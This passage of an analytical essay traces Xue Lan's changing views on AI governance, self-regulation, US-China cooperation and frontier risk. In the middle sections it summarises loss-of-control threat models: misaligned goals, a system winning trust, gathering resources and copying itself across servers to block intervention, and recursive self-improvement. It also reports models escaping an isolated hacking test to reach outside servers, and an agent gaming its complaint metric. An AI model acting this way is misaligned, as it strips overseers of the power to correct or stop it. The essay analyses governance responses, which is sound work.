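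Kuo asked Xue whether the crackdown was a failure of the model or a different kind of agility. By the definition Xue had just given him, the crackdown was fast, but it was neither a partnership nor light. It also exposes a weakness in the idea of partnership, because officials may take a company's agreement as a sign that a rule is sensible when the company is only afraid to object. If regulators want companies to tell them things the regulators don't know, courts or other bodies must be able to restrain the regulators. None of Xue's three elements provides for this.

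In *分布式AI治理*, Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓, 2025), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accepts much of Xue's diagnosis. Jiang agrees that central rules take too long and that regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the people involved. But Jiang wants many voluntary communities rather than quicker central rules. These communities would follow shared rules and use technical means to prove it to one another, with reputation and market pressure as incentives. The state would still deal with behaviour that causes serious harm. Voluntary communities suit a hospital and its software supplier, because both want the product to work, but they do little about a forger who has no wish to join.

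### Can AI companies regulate themselves?

According to Geopolitechs, Xue also encouraged companies to regulate themselves and to learn from international civil aviation and nuclear power stations. Both industries have very good safety records, but neither achieved this through self-regulation alone.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant, and the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare. The operators had a strong reason to take part, because another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants. Most were local monopolies, so they also lost little by sharing what they knew. A federal regulator that could shut a plant down also stood behind the institute.

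Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Governments do most other aviation safety work. They agree on standards through a United Nations agency, certify aircraft and can ground them.

AI companies only partly meet these conditions. A catastrophe caused by one leading developer would probably bring strict rules for all of them, so they share an interest in preventing it. But an ordinary failure, such as a chatbot that discriminates against job applicants, may send customers to a competitor. AI companies also have more to lose from sharing information than the nuclear operators did, because rivals can profit from what they share, for example through the library of failures that Xue proposed in 2025.

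They also lack a good record of near misses. Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, wants the AI field to record them as aviation does, and notes that catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports. Journalists rarely hear about cases where, for example, an engineer stopped an AI agent just before it deleted a customer's database. A confidential reporting system would be fairly cheap, and companies could adopt it more easily than any other part of the aviation analogy.

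Membership is also a problem, because an industry body cannot visit everyone who has downloaded an open model the way a nuclear industry body can visit every reactor, and Xue wants to encourage open source. Self-regulation could therefore work for a small group of leading developers, for the worst accidents, backed by a regulator that can stop a release. By October 2026 Xue himself was more guarded, writing that industry self-regulation offers flexibility but lacks public accountability.

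### Research, the United Nations and the United States

Xue also called for more research on AI safety and for international cooperation on it. This is the only one of his remedies that deals directly with what neither officials nor companies know, since they cannot learn it from each other. Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, made more specific proposals on the same panel. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he wanted labels on AI-generated digital humans, a person or company legally answerable for every robot, stricter supervision for riskier uses, and red lines that developers must not cross. Xue's list had no red lines, which fits his preference for rules that officials can revise.

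In the keynote, Xue summarised China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, in which the government supports discussions under the United Nations on an international AI governance institution. He presented this position favourably, but in his own comment at the forum he doubted whether the United Nations could manage companies. The two views are compatible if the United Nations agrees on principles and national governments enforce them.

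Xue also appealed for cooperation with the United States. Washington described its technology restrictions as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight controls on a few sensitive technologies. Xue asked what counts as a small yard in technology, and said the two countries had to work together on AI to solve humanity's problems. His question is fair, since the same chips can train a weapons system or a medical model. But American officials use the same fact to justify the restrictions, and Xue did not say how Washington could relax them without helping the Chinese military.

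China and the United States cooperated more easily where chips were not involved. On 1 July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. The resolution was not binding, and it dealt with developing countries' access to AI rather than the control of dangerous models.

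Even an agreement between the two powers would leave others out. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against treating AI like nuclear technology and the present rivalry like the Cold War, because the technologies work differently and the comparison overlooks other countries and actors. Jia has written with Xue on agile governance, and the warning applies to some of Xue's advice. Washington and Moscow could limit nuclear weapons between themselves because they owned nearly all of them, but Washington and Beijing cannot recall an open model that people in a hundred other countries have already copied.

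## How ChatGPT bears on his later concern with frontier risks

Most of the governance Xue recommended in 2024 suited chatbots, video generators and the companies that sell them. In the keynote that spring, he also said that people in his field had started to worry about AGI because of ChatGPT.

Xue explains, in Geopolitechs' translation, that in 2020 some technical experts thought it too early to discuss governing AI, which was only beginning to develop, and that "we weren't as concerned" about AGI. He says ChatGPT later led experts to believe that AGI could arrive much sooner than they had expected. They concluded that the world had reached a critical stage and had to push for global governance.

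The conclusion also requires that AGI might be dangerous and that global governance takes a long time to build. Without the first premise, AGI's early arrival would be good news. Xue raised the danger as a question, asking whether AGI could one day become uncontrollable and what conflicts might arise between silicon-based and carbon-based civilisations. The second premise makes the timing matter. If an international agreement takes fifteen years, an expert who expects AGI in fifty years can leave the work to a successor, but one who expects it in ten will think the work should already have begun.

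The step from ChatGPT to AGI is the weakest in his argument. Xue reported that experts had changed their minds, but did not say what about ChatGPT had convinced them or whether they were right. He was less clear about his own view. He included himself in the "we" who had been less concerned in 2020, but said only that "these experts" had revised their expectations. He presumably agreed with them, because he had just written a paper with them.

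### The paper in *Science*

The journal published that paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), on 20 May. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao are listed first among its 25 authors, who also include Xue. He was willing to sign the paper, but he might have written something different alone.

ChatGPT does not appear in the main text. The authors argue from trends instead: every year, investment in training the best models triples, chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these mean roughly tenfold annual growth in effective computing power. The authors don't know when AI will outperform people in many critical fields, but they want governments to take seriously the possibility that it could happen within this decade or the next. Xue's remark about ChatGPT is therefore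 his account of what moved his co-authors, not an argument they published.

They also explain how people might lose control of AI, and warn that humanity could end up marginalised or extinct as a result. Developers train an AI system with a reward signal that captures their aims imperfectly, on data that cannot cover every situation, so it may learn a goal they did not intend. For example, an AI customer service agent rewarded for reducing complaints might learn to make complaining harder. A much more capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across the world's servers to prevent anyone from intervening. People might also hand over control voluntarily, because companies, governments and armies want the efficiency.

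Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, according to Zhong Yan's article *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi. The argument for this risk requires that an AI have a goal that is easier to reach with more resources and fewer interruptions, and that developers fail to notice and correct the goal in time. It doesn't require a humanlike desire for power, so LeCun's objection only partly answers it. The paper concedes that some of these failures had so far occurred only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

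They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety, which suggests how large a change they wanted, though publications don't directly measure spending. In his keynote, Xue had asked for more safety research without naming an amount.

They also want outside auditors to have access to a frontier model from the start of its development. Like aircraft makers, developers should make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. For systems that might escape human control, they say governments must be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy and halt work on them.

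This is as fast as agile governance calls for, but the tools are much stricter than those Xue usually recommends. It also goes beyond the Interim Measures, which exempt research and internal use. The paper lists the exclusion of systems still in development as a limitation of existing government measures. Xue left room for strong measures when he described agile governance in Washington two years later. He said officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is a clear danger to the public interest.

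Tsinghua University's Chinese translation is somewhat weaker than the original. Xue's own institute supplied it, but there is no evidence that he checked it. It replaces the power to "license" development with a power to "manage" it (管理), and omits mandatory whistleblower protection and incident reporting, as well as the point about systems in development. But it keeps the warning of extinction and the power to suspend development, so the changes are more likely due to careless translation than censorship.

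### An earlier version and three joint statements

Xue had already co-authored a first version seven months earlier, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which was posted on 26 October 2023 with 24 authors. It contains the warning about irreversible loss of control, the one-third budget and the powers to license and halt. It may be the global call that Sixth Tone dated to November, since Yao and other Chinese academics were also authors.

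The evidence in this version suggests that Xue used "ChatGPT" partly as shorthand in his keynote. Bengio and colleagues begin with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could not reliably count to ten in 2019. They then discuss GPT-4, released four months after ChatGPT, which developers quickly adapted to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. They were worried about the rate of improvement and the move towards systems that act on their own, which most people noticed only when ChatGPT appeared.

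Xue also joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him as a signatory for Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, but not for the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Yaqin among the signatories of the fifth statement but does not mention Xue, so it is unclear whether he signed.

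The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), matters most here because Xue signed it about three weeks before the report of his keynote appeared. The signatories wanted to forbid AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or consistently deceive their makers about any of this. Xue's advice at the China Development Forum two weeks later included no red lines, but because he had signed the statement, the omission cannot be read as a rejection of them.

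In Venice, Xue and the other signatories called AI safety a global public good, which benefits every country but which each is tempted to leave to the others. In Shanghai, the signatories went further, saying that some AI systems already showed the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

### What he said in 2026

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. Xue spoke alongside Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue's institute, I-AIIG, published his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) and described the event as a joint warning about potential existential risks.

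His own answers were much milder. In the transcript he never mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction. He told Sanders that international efforts were fragmented, for much the same reasons he had given in 2024. He wanted China and the United States to work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, and he rejected the idea that the two are in a race. The only prospect he called frightening was that a few countries and companies would have the most powerful tools and everyone else would have nothing.

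Zeng told the same panel that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xue may well have agreed, but Sanders asked him only about governance.

Xue was blunter in July, in the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated. He called loss of control "the most concerning one" of his three categories of risk, and said that it, like misuse, had already begun to emerge. He reported growing concern that frontier models might have entered a dangerous phase, and said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without further involvement from human engineers, so that nobody could know what level it might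 reach. He said this stage must be avoided.

Xue's condition is close to the first of the Beijing red lines, but slightly looser. If an AI system did all the research and an engineer only approved each new version, the engineer would still be involved, which might satisfy his condition. The Beijing statement would forbid this because it requires human assistance as well as approval. The difference matters because a company is more likely to reduce its engineers' role step by step than to dismiss them all at once.

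Xue also said that people and AI may become partners, but that humanity must retain ultimate control. The interviewer objected that a partner is usually an agent in its own right. Xue accepted that this was a likely point of contention but did not resolve it.

He gave no example of the loss of control that he said had begun to emerge. A good candidate came to light that month when, as Zhong Yan recounts, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for material about the test. Xue may not have known about it, because he seems to have given the interview in mid-July, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zheng Youde's (2026) *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary in the business outlet Yicai, accepts the escape as fact, but separates it from estimates of whether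 the same could happen outside a test and from decisions about what to do. On that view, Xue's claim is reasonable if he meant individual failures of control, but too strong if he meant AI that people can no longer stop.

In August Xue suggested technical red lines modelled on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), a summary of a television conversation. Those rules show that rivals can agree on limits, but they are less useful as a guide to enforcing limits on AI. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but nobody has an equally good measure of how far a model is improving itself.

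Xue's most detailed proposals are in his October article on global governance. He cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking capabilities, as proof that frontier models can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale by themselves. He calls the shortage of shared safety tests and standards a question of survival, not an academic one. He also says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears loss of control and has called for a "pause". Zheng says Amodei called for a slowdown, which is a weaker demand.

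Mythos is an awkward example of loss of control, because a model that finds vulnerabilities when its owner asks is doing what its owner wants. The danger comes from who owns it. China's minister of state security had warned in September that Mythos and an OpenAI model could threaten Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xue's concern about Mythos may therefore have been partly about American power. The models that escaped OpenAI's test would have been a better example, but he does not mention them.

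Xue wants countries to recognise one another's safety tests, beginning in the new World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in Shanghai in July. Each country now uses its own methods, so it is hard for one to check another's results. Mutual recognition would save work and give scientists a reason to keep talking. But the *Science* paper, which Xue co-signed, warns that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out. If China accepted an American pass, a danger that American testers missed would go unnoticed in both countries. It would be safer for countries to accept one another's failing results automatically and treat passes with more suspicion.

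He also expects the first round of official talks between China and the United States to prioritize a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He calls this technical and non-political, and thinks it could build basic trust. Notification could work well for a model that has escaped, since both governments would want to stop it. It would be much harder for a capability like that of Mythos, because a government that finds many vulnerabilities in its rival's software may prefer to exploit them, and telling the rival would reveal how good its own models are. Xue does not say what each side would have to disclose.

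### The speech about applying AI

Xue's speech at Tsinghua's 2026 digital economy conference, translated by Pekingnology, hardly touches on any of this. He argued against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society must adapt to it. He mentioned predictions that AGI would arrive within two or three years and make trillions of dollars of growth inevitable. He disputed that the growth would follow automatically, but not the predicted date.

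His main example was the car. For its first decade or two it was a toy for the rich. Then Ford cut the price of a car from $850 to $300, governments built roads, and petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights followed. After the Second World War, cars reshaped American cities and oil reshaped world politics. Xue compared today's large language models to the engines of early cars, which were of little use to society until the roads, services and rules around them existed.

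This is a good argument about benefits, but the history of the car is a poor guide to loss of control. People developed traffic law over decades of accidents, none of which threatened society as a whole. In the July interview, Xue said that society no longer has decades to adapt. A model that improved itself beyond anyone's control in a company's data centre could also be dangerous before the public had used it, without any equivalent of the roads and petrol stations that cars needed. The speech and the interview are compatible because AI's worst risk, unlike its benefits, may not depend on society adopting it.

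The subject explains better than the audience why the speech is so different from the 2024 keynote. The keynote was about the governance challenges of developing AI, while the 2026 speech was about applying it in society. Xue apparently gave both at the same annual conference, and in 2024 he told that audience about threats to human survival. The speech and the People's Daily interview appeared within days of each other at the end of July, so he had not lost interest in the danger in the meantime.

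He also doesn't seem to reserve his warnings for foreign audiences. At a meeting about existential risk in Washington, he was milder than he was with the Communist Party's main newspaper. The setting and the questions clearly affect what he talks about, but his statements don't divide simply between Chinese and foreign audiences.

### ChatGPT and the other causes

The timing favours Xue's own explanation. The October 2023 version of the paper seems to be the first text under his name to warn about loss of control, and it came eleven months after ChatGPT. The idea was available to him earlier. His expert committee had asked developers in 2019 to study the risks of increasingly advanced AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. He apparently did little with the idea for several years, which supports his claim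 that something then changed, although the record of what he said in those years is thin.

His co-authors' influence is better seen as part of this explanation than as an alternative to it. Xue is a policy scholar and has to rely largely on people who build AI to judge when AGI might arrive. By his account ChatGPT changed their minds, and they probably helped change his. The connection has lasted. In 2026 he served in a personal capacity on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), with Bengio, Yao, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sören Mindermann, one of its two lead writers, also co-wrote the October 2023 paper. If these scientists had raised the alarm over GPT-4 instead, Xue would probably have joined them a few months later.

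Official policy came too late to have started his concern. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials first described an explicit loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, in a safety framework written under the internet regulator's guidance, nearly a year after Xue had signed such a warning. Xue and the other scientists may even have influenced the policy. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue presented their red lines to senior officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Carnegie Endowment names Xue as one of the key figures elevated by China's new AI safety body. But no document shows that he or the other scientists contributed to the framework.

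Policy had more effect on how he spoke in 2026. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. Zhong Yan's article that month called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure this, and Xue's October article lists the same measures in the same order. Both articles also object to other countries stretching the idea of national security. This shared wording is poor evidence of Xue's private views, though the official line probably made it easier for him, as a government adviser, to say in People's Daily that loss of control is the most concerning risk.

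Newer models best explain Xue's growing urgency about frontier risks. In 2024 he asked whether AGI might one day become uncontrollable. In 2026 he said that loss of control had begun to emerge, and in October he pointed to Mythos and to Amodei's fears. ChatGPT can't explain that change, because it was more than three years old by then and could do far less than the newer models.
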